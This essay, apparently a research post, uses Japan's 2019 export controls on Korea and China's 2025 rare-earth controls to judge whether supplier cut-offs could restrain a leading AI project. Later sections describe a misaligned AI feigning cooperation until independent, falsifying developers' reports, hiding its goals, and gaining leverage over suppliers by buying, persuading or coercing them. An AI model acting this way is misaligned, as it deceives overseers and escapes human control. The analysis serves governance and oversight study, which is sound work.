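In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chip-making materials: photoresist, high-purity hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Japan cited security, but the two countries were in a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the Second World War. South Korea bought more than 90% of its photoresist from Japan, and Samsung and SK Hynix could not make advanced chips without it.

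Neither company had to make serious production cuts. Both had stocks, Japan approved some shipments within weeks, and Samsung found photoresist at a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. By January 2020, about six months after the controls began, a Korean company could make very pure hydrogen fluoride in large quantities. Korean imports of the chemical from Japan fell by more than 80% within two years. Photoresist was harder to replace, and most of it still came from Japan.

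Korea held out for almost four years. In March 2023, a new Korean president announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims, and Japan lifted the controls that month. Korea made the larger concession, but by then its chip makers were no longer short of anything. The new government's wish for closer security ties explains the concession better than the controls do.

China's controls on rare earths worked much faster. In April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan, while companies with larger stocks kept producing.

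American and Chinese negotiators reached a deal in June 2025. China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States lifted limits on chip design software that it had imposed in May. By then the US government had learned that American factories would run short within weeks. Building substitutes will take years. In July the Pentagon agreed to support a large American magnet factory that was due to open in 2028.

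The two cases differ mainly in timing. Korean chip makers had enough stock and Japanese shipments to last until they found other sources. American car makers ran out of magnets about three years before new factories could supply them, and their government had something it could quickly offer in exchange. A leading AI project that lost its rented data centers would be in the car makers' position. One that lost only new chips would be closer to the Korean chip makers' position, with better software in place of the new chips.

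### What a threat needs to succeed

The threat of a cut-off will change what a project does only if outsiders notice the danger in time, agree on what to threaten and what to ask for, stay united while the project looks for the member most likely to give in, accept their own losses, and act before the project can replace what they supply. All of this is harder if the project appears cooperative until it no longer needs its suppliers. The project's leaders might plan this, or a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) might do it without their knowledge.

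Outsiders who count a project's chips learn little about its software and nothing about an AI system's intentions. Suppliers would have no obvious reason to investigate further if the project passed its audits and paid its bills. If a misaligned AI also wrote the reports its developers relied on, the developers might be as badly informed as everyone else.

Governments would find it hard to agree without clear evidence. Some might want the project to pause, others might want it to share its technology, and its home government might want it to go faster. A project that seems helpful also has defenders among the people who use its AI every day and have seen it behave well.

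The number of parties that must take part in a cut-off depends on the input, and cut-offs that one party can impose alone tend to take effect slowly. ASML could refuse alone, but this might not affect the project for years. A cloud cut-off would affect the project immediately, but several competitors would have to give up business. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. The home government is the main exception, because it could order every domestic cloud company to stop service on the same day if it had the legal authority and wanted to.

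If the owners of the project's chips refused to keep renting to it, the harm would fall mostly on other people. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, OpenAI's end-2025 fleet would rent for about $23 billion a year, and in a shortage the owners could soon find new customers. But the hospitals, banks and ministries that relied on the project's AI would have to change suppliers or stop work. This harm would grow with every year that the project behaved well and sold more.

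An embargo may take effect too late to stop a patient project. Suppose the project will have its own chip supply in month 30, roughly the earliest date for a new fab with very capable AI engineers. An inspector finds something alarming in month 20, and governments agree on an embargo in month 24. If the embargo takes a year to hurt the project, it does so in month 36, six months too late. Ending the project's data center leases in month 24 would still work, unless the project had already moved to its own data centers.

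But to look cooperative and keep its suppliers, the project may have to let inspectors in, accept audits and leave others in control of some machines, and each of these gives outsiders another chance to find out what it is doing. If an AI hides its goals and waits, its developer may also retrain it, or replace it with a model that doesn't share those goals, before it acts. Outsiders get the most from their leverage if they ask for access early, without waiting for proof of bad intentions, while the project still needs them and would find a refusal hard to explain.

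### Needing supplies without needing consent

A project can need a supplier's product without needing the supplier's free agreement, although most arguments about leverage assume it needs both. European empires depended for centuries on crops and metals from colonies whose people had never agreed to supply them. A project, or an AI system within it, might get what it needs by buying a supplier, persuading its managers or coercing them. The project would still depend on chips and machines as much as before, but the people who made them could no longer refuse to supply it.

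Buying takes only money, so a rich project could try it early, especially with the many sellers of ordinary parts and materials. The project could also try persuasion early, which works best when it has a good reputation. Governments can block some of this. Dutch law, for instance, lets the government stop a foreign takeover of a company with sensitive technology.

The usual reply to the idea that a project could coerce its suppliers is that it would need power it doesn't yet have. A company that rents its data centers can't threaten the Taiwanese government, and if it could, it would already have the dominance the argument is supposed to explain. Economic size alone wouldn't be enough. The American economy is more than ten times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Forced labor is also least useful where suppliers are hardest to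 replace, because an unwilling engineer can ruin a batch of chips in ways an overseer would struggle to detect.

This reply is strong for a project acting alone at the start. It is weaker if a powerful state backs the project, because the state already has means of coercion, or if suppliers rely on the project's AI and would be hurt by losing it. A project might also gain power over a supplier long before it could replace that supplier's product. For example, it might still need ASML's machines for years after ASML could no longer refuse to supply them.
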